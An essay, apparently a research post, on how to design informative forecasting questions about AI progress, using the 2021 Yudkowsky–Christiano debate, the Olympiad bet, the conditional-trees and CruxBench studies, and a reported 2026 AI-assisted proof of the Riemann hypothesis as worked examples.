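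Ngo seems to be right about the logic, but the distinction still has some use. The probability of a forecast that depends on one mechanism is the probability that the reasoning about the mechanism is sound, multiplied by the probability that the mechanism matters. If these are 90% and 50%, the forecast gets 45%. The deep learning revolution was evidence about the second probability. It taught us little about whether a sufficiently capable AI could improve itself explosively, because no such AI existed. Yudkowsky said he had only ever meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would get there.

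Yudkowsky's record should make us less confident that he can pick the mechanism that matters, and his forecast of catastrophe depends on his having picked correctly. He admitted that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways. Ngo concluded that another surprising revolution would make the forecast less likely, even if we can't say what it would be. Yudkowsky was willing to expect a surprise, but he objected to counting on a helpful one. The surprise of the 2010s brought AI sooner than either side of the 2008 debate had argued, so it gives little support to the hope that the next one will make AI safer.

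### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky's defenders often say that an outcome is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. A physicist could have worked out that a rocket can reach the moon long before anyone could say when one would. If AI is like this, it is unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky for forecasts about the next three years.

Some endpoints are easier to predict than the paths that lead to them. Pour a litre of water at 80°C into a litre at 20°C in an insulated tank, and the mixture will settle at about 50°C, though nobody could trace the path of a single molecule. The prediction works because the total energy stays the same and practically every path leads to the same result. Physicists have also tested such predictions many times. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if his claims were like thermodynamics, he would simply say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would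 be no debate.

Chess against a stronger player is a closer comparison. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because then he could play as well as the grandmaster, but he can predict that he'll lose. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points a game, counting a draw as half, and one rated 800 points higher should score 0.99. We can be this sure because the ratings come from earlier games, the players want opposite results, and neither can leave the game. If the beginner can decline to play or choose his opponent, we can no longer use the ratings to predict what will happen.

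A ball balanced on a ridge is different because a small push decides which valley it ends in, and nobody can predict the endpoint without knowing about the push. The claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity, which many of Yudkowsky's critics would accept, resembles the chess example. Whether people build a superintelligence before they learn to control it may be more like the ball, because it depends on which methods work first, how long researchers have to study weaker systems, and what governments do.

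Yudkowsky's guesses about the path have been mixed, as he would expect. In the same conversation, he said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that held impressively humanlike conversations, and companies have since released some. He also expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars became commercial, though two months later he said only that this wouldn't surprise him. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities. Neither result is much evidence about the endpoint, and the good guess deserves no more weight than the bad one.

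To show that the endpoint is predictable here, someone would need evidence that different paths lead to the same kind of AI. Yudkowsky's advance prediction suggests an experiment in which researchers offer many choices between risky outcomes to AI systems of different abilities from different companies, vary the setting, and check whether one set of utilities and probabilities explains each system's choices. If more capable systems are more consistent however they were trained, that would support him against the rival account in which values depend on the situation. He would also need to show that the systems want similar things, or at least things that people would regret, since an agent can be perfectly consistent and still harmless. If what they want still depends on how each company trained them, the endpoint depends on the path, and he would have to predict both.

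## What makes a prediction informative

An experiment on how consistently AI systems choose is worth running only if the rival accounts predict different results. People can work out how much they should expect to learn from a test before running it, which lets them compare possible tests.

### Expected weight of evidence

To value a question in advance, we can take the bits of evidence that each answer would provide and average them, weighting each answer by its probability. The models disagree about those probabilities, so we first have to suppose that one model is right. If it is A, the expected weight of evidence is the sum, over all outcomes, of

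P(outcome under A) × log₂ [P(outcome under A) / P(outcome under B)]

Suppose model A gives an event a 70% chance and model B gives it 30%. A gains 1.22 bits over B if the event happens and loses 1.22 if it doesn't, so if A's probability is correct, its expected gain is 0.7 × 1.22 − 0.3 × 1.22, or 0.49 bits. If the probabilities are instead 97% and 95%, A gains only 0.03 bits when the event happens and loses 0.74 when it doesn't, for an expected gain of 0.007 bits.

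Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes 6.6 bits of evidence, so we should expect to need about 14 independent questions of the first kind, or more than 900 of the second.

A good question and a useless one often differ only in their threshold. In this invented example, two models forecast the number of industrial robots bought worldwide in a future year.

| Robots bought | Probability under A | Probability under B | Expected bits if A is right | Expected bits if B is right |
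|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 97% | 95% | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| More than 2 million | 70% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| More than 4 million | 20% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The last row shows that a question can be worth more if one model is right than if the other is. *Scoring alternative forecast distributions* describes the sum as an expected difference between two forecasts' scores, and this difference isn't symmetric. Asking for the probability of each of the four ranges that these thresholds create is worth 0.89 bits if A is right and 0.59 if B is, more than any of the yes-or-no questions.

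A high likelihood ratio doesn't by itself make a question valuable. If A gives an event a 0.1% chance and B gives it 0.001%, the event would favour A by 100 to 1. But it will almost certainly not happen, so the question is worth only about 0.005 bits.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

Someone deciding what to do about AI may care more about whether a catastrophe will happen than about which model is right. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore measures a question's value of information, which is how much its answer would change a person's belief about a final outcome.

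The calculation starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability *x*, it is

H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*)

which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. Let *p* be someone's current probability for the final outcome and *q* her probability that the answer to the question is yes. A yes would move her to *p*₁ and a no to *p*₀. As Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it,

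value of information = H(*p*) − *q* H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)

A question can be worth at most H(*p*), since no answer can remove more uncertainty than a person has. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports scores as a percentage of that maximum. One forecaster in the study gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but would raise that to 10% if AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections or travel by 2030. The forecaster gave such a shutout a 0.5% chance, so the extinction estimate should fall to about 0.05% if it doesn't happen. The question of whether it will happen is worth 0.0029 bits to this forecaster, or 25% of the maximum of 0.0114 bits.

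Value of information and expected weight of evidence are both measured in bits, but they are different quantities. If someone starts at even odds between models A and B, and asks a yes-or-no question to which A assigns a 70% chance of "yes" and B assigns 30%, she will end up either 70% or 30% sure of A. Her uncertainty about which model is right falls from 1 bit to 0.88, so the value of information is 0.12 bits, while the expected weight of evidence is 0.49 bits. If A and B imply the same risk of extinction, learning the answer doesn't change her estimate of that risk.

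The value of discrimination is how far an answer would shrink the gap between two people. McCaslin and colleagues measure their disagreement by supposing each of them right in turn and adding the two expected weights of evidence. For probabilities *x* and *y*, this comes to

D(*x*, *y*) = (*x* − *y*) × log₂ [odds of *x* / odds of *y*]

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now, minus the disagreement they should expect after the answer:

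D(now) − *r* D(after yes) − (1 − *r*) D(after no)

Here *r* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. The table compares two invented questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried person's risk estimate: now, after yes, after no | 20%, 30%, 10% | 20%, 35%, 5% |
| Sceptic's risk estimate: now, after yes, after no | 2%, 15%, 0.6% | 2%, 3.5%, 0.5% |
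| Probability of yes: worried person, sceptic | 50%, 10% | 50%, 50% |
| Value of information, share of maximum: worried person, sceptic | 6%, 25% | 15%, 7% |
| Value of discrimination, share of current disagreement | 46% | −6% |

Both people would learn something from the answer to the second question, but they should expect to disagree slightly more afterwards because both would change their estimates by the same factor. The answer to the first question should remove almost half of their disagreement, mainly because a yes would alarm the sceptic.

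### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviewing experts could produce more informative questions about AI than those already popular on forecasting websites. They interviewed three superforecasters (generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments) and 21 experts on AI and related risks.

In an hour-long interview, each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. They then looked for earlier events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot. These events formed a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and shows how the risk changes along each branch. The study offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

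A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick judgements to choose most of the questions for a longer survey, in which the same people had about 20 minutes per question. The eight assessed 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

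Eleven experts who were worried about AI also scored some of the questions. They put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% among the superforecasters. The table gives the average value of information in each group, as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little good | 6.34% | Not asked |
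| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, elections or travel by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently safe in its aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a particular Turing test by 2030 (popular question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (popular question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

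Even the answer to the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Both the superforecasters and the experts learned something from questions about concrete harm, but the experts cared much more about whether developers had managed to make AI safe.

The result is encouraging, but the panel was tiny. One forecaster reached 25% on the question about bank accounts and elections, and that answer accounts for most of the question's average, which would otherwise be about 0.5%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, without that answer, the interview questions due by 2030 would be about six times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison also slightly favors the interviews, because people on forecasting websites often choose questions that interest them for their own sake.

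A deeper problem is that the scores depend on people's guesses about how they would change their minds. The forecasters often began with contradictory answers, such as giving a higher probability to extinction and an earlier event both happening than to extinction alone. Two of them roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction between July 2023 and the following spring. All eight had already discussed the subject at length in the project behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, so inexperience doesn't explain the contradictions or the revisions. It will take years to check whether they react as they said they would, because none of the 13 interview questions is due before 2030.

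It can even be unclear whether an event should raise or lower a forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" as without one. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting.

*CruxBench* uses real changes in belief instead of guesses. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to write questions that would be settled within a given month and bear on one of 293 events traded on Polymarket, a prediction market. They compared the market's price in the day before each answer with its price in the day after. Prices moved by an average of 0.016 bits after answers to questions from the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.007 bits around a randomly chosen moment. The method needs a busy market and an answer that arrives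 soon, so it can't replace human judgement about extinction. Other news may also have moved the price on the same day.

### Why the 2021 disputants struggled to bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano expected very different final years, but they found almost no questions about the near future on which their odds would differ. Cotra suggested choosing a set of benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and betting on how many would show faster progress than the trend within two or three years.

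Yudkowsky expected the negotiations to fail because both men thought their own model fitted ordinary life, so both would consult the same graphs. He imagined Christiano agreeing to bet that the time AI takes to go from human level to far above it would keep shrinking, and himself objecting that his own model predicted this trend, while Christiano's should predict a constant time. If both men forecast by extending the same trend line, the likelihood ratio is 1, even if their models differ.

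He suggested that neither of them should see the graphs. Someone would tell them the values for, say, 2010 and 2011, and they would estimate the later ones from their models. This is a good idea, though as he noted, it works only for people who don't already know the field.

Some events could help one side if they happened without helping the other if they didn't. Yudkowsky said he would concede a great victory to Christiano if ordinary, fairly good programmers came to earn $20 million a year, or if someone spent $10 trillion on training one model. But Christiano's view didn't predict either event soon, so Yudkowsky couldn't claim a win if neither had happened yet. A deadline would partly solve this. In the last row of the robot example, B gains 0.31 bits if sales stay below 4 million, but only because the question names a year.

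Christiano had also pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't collect on a bet that the world would end. The usual remedy is for the person who expects disaster to take the money first. If he gets $100 now and owes $200 in ten years, he breaks even at a 50% chance of disaster, ignoring interest. This solves the payment problem, but everyone still has to wait ten years for the evidence. Yudkowsky wanted to earn credibility while there was "still a year or two left on the timeline".

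Benchmarks give clear, dated results, but developers can train for them. Yudkowsky therefore expected scores to stay on trend even if they stopped reflecting real ability. He thought people's sense of whether a system was intelligent would be harder to fool, but much harder to measure and bet on. Christiano feared the same problem, in which no measure people were tracking would jump, Yudkowsky would point to some new use of AI that nobody had measured, and Christiano would reply that it wasn't worth much.

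The easier a quantity was to bet on, the less they seemed to disagree about it. The Mathematical Olympiad was an exception.

### Working back from the final years

Yudkowsky thought starting with bets was too ambitious. He proposed starting with the last years before AI overtakes humanity, where the two models clearly differed, and working back to earlier events. For each event, they would ask whether it would feel more like living in one model's predicted world or the other's. An event could help distinguish the models even if neither ruled it out or predicted when it would happen.

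Yudkowsky called Christiano's prediction about the doubling of world output "overly valid", because it followed so directly from Christiano's premises that it gave them nothing new to observe. He wanted something that Christiano's model allowed but that would still worry him. He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI had much effect on economic growth.

Christiano also described other observations that would support Yudkowsky's view. AI could be capable of running an automated factory that builds other factories, yet have very little economic effect. Or it could be capable of replacing human programmers completely while investment in improving it stayed small. In both cases, people would be leaving an enormous opportunity unused, which rarely happens for long under the gradualist model.

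This approach avoids the problem of shared trend lines and is probably the best way to find candidate questions. But the feeling that an event belongs to one world gives only the direction of the evidence, so the disputants still need probabilities. They also need assumptions that connect the final years to the event. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes the same difficulty in research on consciousness. When an experiment mainly tests one theory, supporters of another may need extra assumptions to predict anything, and they have little confidence in the resulting prediction. If researchers insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction, the test may not be central to any of them.

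People who disagree may not divide the world into the same parts. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* warns that they often see the world differently, which makes it hard to compare their views by asking everyone how the same events bear on one final question. Yudkowsky and Christiano had this problem when they disagreed about which event in AI corresponds to the Wright brothers' first flight.

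### Turning a model into a question

Two people who want to test their models could proceed as follows, using Christiano's factory as an example.

1. Each describes the final years under their own model, including who builds the most powerful AI, who pays for it, and what the economy looks like. The gradualist describes factories and robots multiplying. The holder of the threshold view describes a fairly normal economy.

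2. They work back to something that people could observe within a few years, such as yearly sales of industrial robots.

3. They write down what else could produce the same result. Low sales might mean that nobody is using capable AI, as the threshold view expects, or that AI can't yet run a factory, which would suit the slow-change view. They could therefore ask about sales only if an AI has already run a factory for six months without human help. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine conditions in this way. If the first condition is too unlikely, though, the question will probably never apply.

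4. They choose a date, a source for the figures and a rule for unclear cases, then invent awkward cases to test the wording. Yudkowsky did this with Christiano by imagining an impressive new translation program from DeepMind. Christiano immediately wanted to know how good Google's translations were by then, and whether the new program was expensive to use. Small differences in wording matter. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, two systems in *CruxBench* wrote questions about whether the police would catch a suspect. The question that required only an identification or arrest captured a market movement worth 0.135 bits. The other also required charges, which came four days later, and captured 0.002.

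5. Each privately writes down a probability for every range of outcomes, and they reveal their answers together. They calculate the expected weight of evidence both ways. If it is close to zero, they move the thresholds or drop the question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a useful check, which is that two good forecasters could reasonably give very different answers and that further research should be able to change them.

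6. Each also writes down how a high or low result would change their estimate of catastrophe. This gives the value of information and the value of discrimination, and shows whether the answer matters to anything beyond the argument about models.

7. They repeat this for perhaps a dozen questions that don't all depend on the same event. Even at half a bit each, a single answer will often favour the wrong model. With probabilities of 70% and 30%, that happens three times in ten.

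## Tests of sudden jumps in Go, Olympiad mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to following a procedure like this when they bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2021, before the bet, they had argued about Go, where DeepMind's programs had already beaten the best human players. Both men knew the outcome, so either model could only retrodict it. The example still shows how much the size of a jump depends on how people measure it.

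### How far ahead of the trend DeepMind was

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, a much stronger version that learned entirely from games against itself. Christiano called it AlphaZero, but that is the name of a later program that also plays chess.

Yudkowsky saw all this as a sudden leap. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano compared it with the earlier trend, saying Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. (A player who is three stones weaker starts with three extra pieces on the board to make the game even.) In 2012 the best programs were about as good as a strong amateur. The AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was four or five stones better, which is roughly on trend.

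AlphaZero then added about eight more stones. Christiano estimated that it was 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those to extra computing power, and put the lead at six years. He suspected that DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the gap, so he settled on five years.

Yudkowsky doubted that handicap stones were a good unit, and Elo ratings seemed to him the obvious choice. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and said he wouldn't have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee after giving him a nine-stone handicap. He also worried that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight because it made AlphaGo look predictable.

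Christiano answered that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he only meant a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points, at which the stronger player scores about 79%. But when he recalculated in Elo points, AlphaZero's lead over the trend grew. It was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five.

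| Christiano's successive estimates | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| In stones, after allowing for computing power | 6 |
| The same, with a discount for DeepMind's rating method | 5 |
| In Elo points, with no adjustments | 11 |
| In Elo points, after allowing for hardware and for the rating method | 7 to 9 |
| Best guess, which he added to the log later | 10 |

Much of the change between the estimates came from rounding. At 230 points a stone, the 3,200 points are 13.9 stones, which put AlphaZero about 9 years ahead at one stone (230 points) a year but 11 years ahead at 200 points a year. Christiano also used a slightly different total and a smaller allowance for computing power in the later estimate. Each choice was reasonable, but AI Impacts, which looked for jumps of at least ten years' progress, would have counted his last estimate and ignored his second.

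The 3,200-point gap is uncertain too. Under the Elo formula, it means the weaker program would score about one point in 100 million games. Nobody can check that directly, so the figure has to come from adding up smaller gaps between intermediate programs. Christiano pointed out that ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate those gaps.

Christiano accepted that ten years was "just a lot bigger than 5", but not that it favoured Yudkowsky's model. Very few people had been working on Go, and his own model allows big jumps in neglected fields. In his view, AlphaGo had added neural networks to existing Go algorithms in almost the most straightforward way, and an earlier paper on using such networks for Go had made it easy to foresee. Yudkowsky would have been impressed by a recorded prediction of the win, and asked whether Christiano had made one. Christiano said he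 had made the same arguments at the time and offered to search his old comments, but neither man produced a forecast from that period.

Yudkowsky's forecast hadn't been bold either. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and he had not disagreed with them. If Christiano's model would also have assigned 20%, the win doesn't favor either side. If it would have assigned 10%, the win is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor.

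Yudkowsky concluded that people can always find a smooth curve afterwards, because "trend lines permit anything". That is a fair warning in general, but in this case the trend line came first, and Christiano used it to measure a large departure. They still disagreed about whether Go was a field in which Christiano's model rules out such departures.

### The Olympiad bet

The idea for a better test came from the same conversation. When Yudkowsky predicted that AI would keep crossing the range of human ability faster, as it had in Go compared with chess, Christiano asked him to pick a subject. Christiano offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a typical high-school student to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and to let Yudkowsky bet against him.

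The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points. A gold medal usually takes about five correct solutions, though four are sometimes enough.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky exchanged probabilities in November 2021, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms early the next year. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to work under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition to build such a system. Christiano gave this a probability of at most 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years.

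Yudkowsky hadn't looked into the question much. He objected to the Grand Challenge's rule that the AI's code must be public before the contest, and said his 16% was the probability that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would earn Yudkowsky more if he won. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated his probability as exactly 16%.

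Readers found ways for an AI to win without being very good at mathematics. One, who had helped judge a similar contest, pointed out that in 2015 five of the six problems were of types that specialised software might handle. Such a program could have scored 35 points even with no hope of solving the sixth. Christiano agreed that an AI had four chances and needed only one lucky year. His firmer prediction was about the hardest problems. He had defined these as problem 6 in each contest, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

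In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. Silver didn't count for the bet. Christiano had given "bronze or silver" a probability of perhaps 20% and said beforehand that he would not change his mind over it. Nature published DeepMind's work in November 2025, according to the website of Lean, the proof-checking language that DeepMind used.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Each company's AI solved five of the six problems within the time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary English. One reader thought OpenAI's result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. A prediction market on the question soon settled as "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

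Both systems failed on problem 6, so they did not refute Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem. The prediction came closer to failing the year before, when DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, though it took longer than the contest allows. But because that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, and the system couldn't solve it.

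### What the gold medals are worth as evidence

The gold medals were twice as likely on Yudkowsky's probability as on Christiano's, so they give him one bit. Four years without gold would have favoured Christiano by 92% to 84%, a ratio of 1.095, or 0.13 bits. The expected weight of evidence was therefore

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits if Yudkowsky's probability was right

0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits if Christiano's was

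That is about a tenth of what a question yields when the probabilities are 70% and 30%. It would take more than 130 such bets to move someone from even odds to 100 to 1. This bet was informative only because the unlikely outcome occurred.

Christiano originally advised anyone who gave the two men equal weight to give Yudkowsky twice as much if he won. A reader thought 1.05 times as much would be more reasonable. Another noted that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people want to compare their models. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. A third reader had posted a probability of 30%, which earned 1.9 bits against Christiano, and said it was just an intuition. Since someone could beat both men on intuition alone, the result is little evidence for or against the theories behind their numbers.

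Christiano also stated how a gold medal would change his beliefs. The last column below follows from his figures but isn't in his post. It can be calculated because his present belief must equal the average of his possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities.

| | Before | If AI won gold | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the world by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| Takeoff is abrupt | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

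The first change doubles the odds, which is one bit of evidence. The second multiplies them by 2.3, or 1.2 bits. That second change implies that Christiano thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be abrupt and 6% likely otherwise. These figures can differ from the single bit in the bet without contradiction, because they concern the future of AI and the bet concerns which man to trust.

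It is less clear that the result should have changed his view of takeoff so much. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff was limited by engineering effort and social factors rather than by slow scaling. Yet in the same post he gave several reasons why the bet was a limited test. Few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, so a gold medal would be little evidence about sudden progress in crowded fields. There was also hardly any trend to break, and he thought he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods.

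The date AI reached gold does not show whether it got there by a sudden jump or a fast, steady climb, so the results from earlier years matter more. AI missed gold by a point in 2024, and a year later two competing companies got the same score in the same month. That looks like quick progress in a field that had become crowded, rather than one company jumping ahead from far behind. Christiano had also told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he expected such climbs to take years rather than decades. The result is decent evidence that AI was improving faster than he and the forecasters in a 2022 tournament had expected, but someone applying his rule today should probably put the chance of an abrupt takeoff well below 50%.

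### Two forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis

In September 2021 the two men had also discussed a harder problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points closely tied to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all these points have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 130 more. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 in this case.

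Yudkowsky said his model allowed a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis long before AI transformed the economy. In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he imagined a stunning machine proof persuading Jeff Bezos to spend $50 billion on the next system, a system that then ended the world. He thought this would be an odd coincidence under Christiano's model, in which investment follows profit.

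Christiano gave a one-in-three chance to an automated proof before world output had sustained growth of 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Those numbers would have made it an excellent question. A proof coming first would have provided 1.4 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and growth coming first 2.7 bits for Christiano's.

But Yudkowsky was confident that AI would not raise growth that far before the end of the world, and much less confident that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by then. He put the probability of a proof by then at about 65% if the end was relatively far off and 40% if it was within about five years, because the faster AI advanced, the less likely anyone was to get round to this problem. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI.

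So Christiano's one in three and Yudkowsky's 40 to 65% are answers to different questions. To compare them, we need a probability for each event that could happen first. The figures in this table are invented, but they roughly fit what the two men said.

| What happens first | Christiano's model | Yudkowsky's model |
|---|---|---|
| A machine proof | 33% | 50% |
| Sustained growth of 7% a year | 65% | 5% |
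| The end of the world | 2% | 45% |

On these figures, a proof favours Yudkowsky by 1.5 to 1, or 0.6 bits. If they had agreed to cancel the bet should the world end first, the relevant probabilities would be 34% and 91%, close to what Christiano guessed, and a proof would seem to favour Yudkowsky by 2.7 to 1. That ratio leaves out some evidence against him, because under his model there was a large chance that nobody would be alive to see the question settled.

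Two days later Christiano weakened the test further by saying that a proof would be "not that surprising", though he didn't give a new number. He now put formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the order in which AI might learn to do useful things, perhaps earlier, because it resembles board games and an obvious approach already seemed to be working. He also thought 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first.

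Suppose Yudkowsky's 40 to 65% also roughly applies to a proof before 7% growth, since his model nearly rules out such growth. Compared with Christiano's original one in three, a proof would then provide 0.3 to 1 bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If Christiano's revised view amounts to 50%, the likelihood ratio of Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's is 0.8 to 1.3, so a proof could slightly favour Christiano.

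Yudkowsky himself warned that the problem might be "unfairly targetable", meaning that current techniques might solve it while still being far from general intelligence. He liked it as a bet partly because this gave him a better chance of winning.

### The proof of November 2026

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the main breakthrough to 15 November. By the next day, he and Claude had also proved the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

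Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, in which a computer can check every step, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for an ordinary paper. Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is actually the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that themselves. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that these communities ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

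Christiano's forecast was about an "automated" proof, but a human played an important part in this one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge began with an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

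If "automated" means someone types in the problem and a machine returns the proof, this doesn't qualify. Most people would probably count it anyway, since the machine did the part that the human could not do and still can't fully explain. The two men never wrote down a rule for this case. A strict rule would also have considered how much the human contributed to choosing the method, which matters for judging whether Claude could do similar work on a problem that nobody knows how to start.

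### Whether the proof was a jump

Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that he had not seen the proof coming and doubted that any human was close to one (NTV, *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu*, 2026). Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has since made public an unfinished human attempt of more than 900 pages. newmoney's *Λύθηκε το μεγαλύτερο άλυτο μυστήριο των μαθηματικών 167 χρόνια μετά* reports that analysts had expected the problem to stay open until at least 2035. A month before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's foremost mathematicians, had suggested that humans and AI might solve it around 2050.

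Surprise shows that the forecasts were wrong, but ability may still have grown steadily. A proof is either complete or not, so a system that improves a little every month will still go from no proof to a proof on a single day. Earlier results are a better guide to whether its ability jumped. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem, and in August he announced results on two more, according to *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026). Also in August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis.

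On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on open problems. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that one of them concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that only requires the zeros to keep a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie, instead of all falling on its centre line. Häggström still calls the November proof a huge surprise. But OpenAI had announced work on a partial version of the problem six weeks earlier, and AI had been solving famous problems for months. This looks like very fast progress by large, competing laboratories, which Christiano's model allows.

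In 2021, Christiano dismissed AlphaGo as an example of a jump because it combined known methods. He said he would have been surprised if that straightforward approach had failed and a cleverer one like AlphaZero had achieved something as impressive as proving the Riemann hypothesis. Nothing in the public account of the proof fits that description. Alpöge used an unreleased model from a series that was already producing new mathematics, although Anthropic could have made an important undisclosed change to it.

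The news alarmed Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that, over three decades, this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when a weapon needs 90%. He argued that the methods should extend to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

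Yudkowsky deserves credit for naming the event five years ahead, but neither he nor Christiano gave a date for it, so its early arrival doesn't count in favour of either. He now also argues that earlier AI results might have been the famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, whereas people had picked this one beforehand. That addresses one kind of selection, but it doesn't remove his own worry from 2021. A problem chosen in advance can still suit a particular technique, especially when a computer can check every step of the answer.

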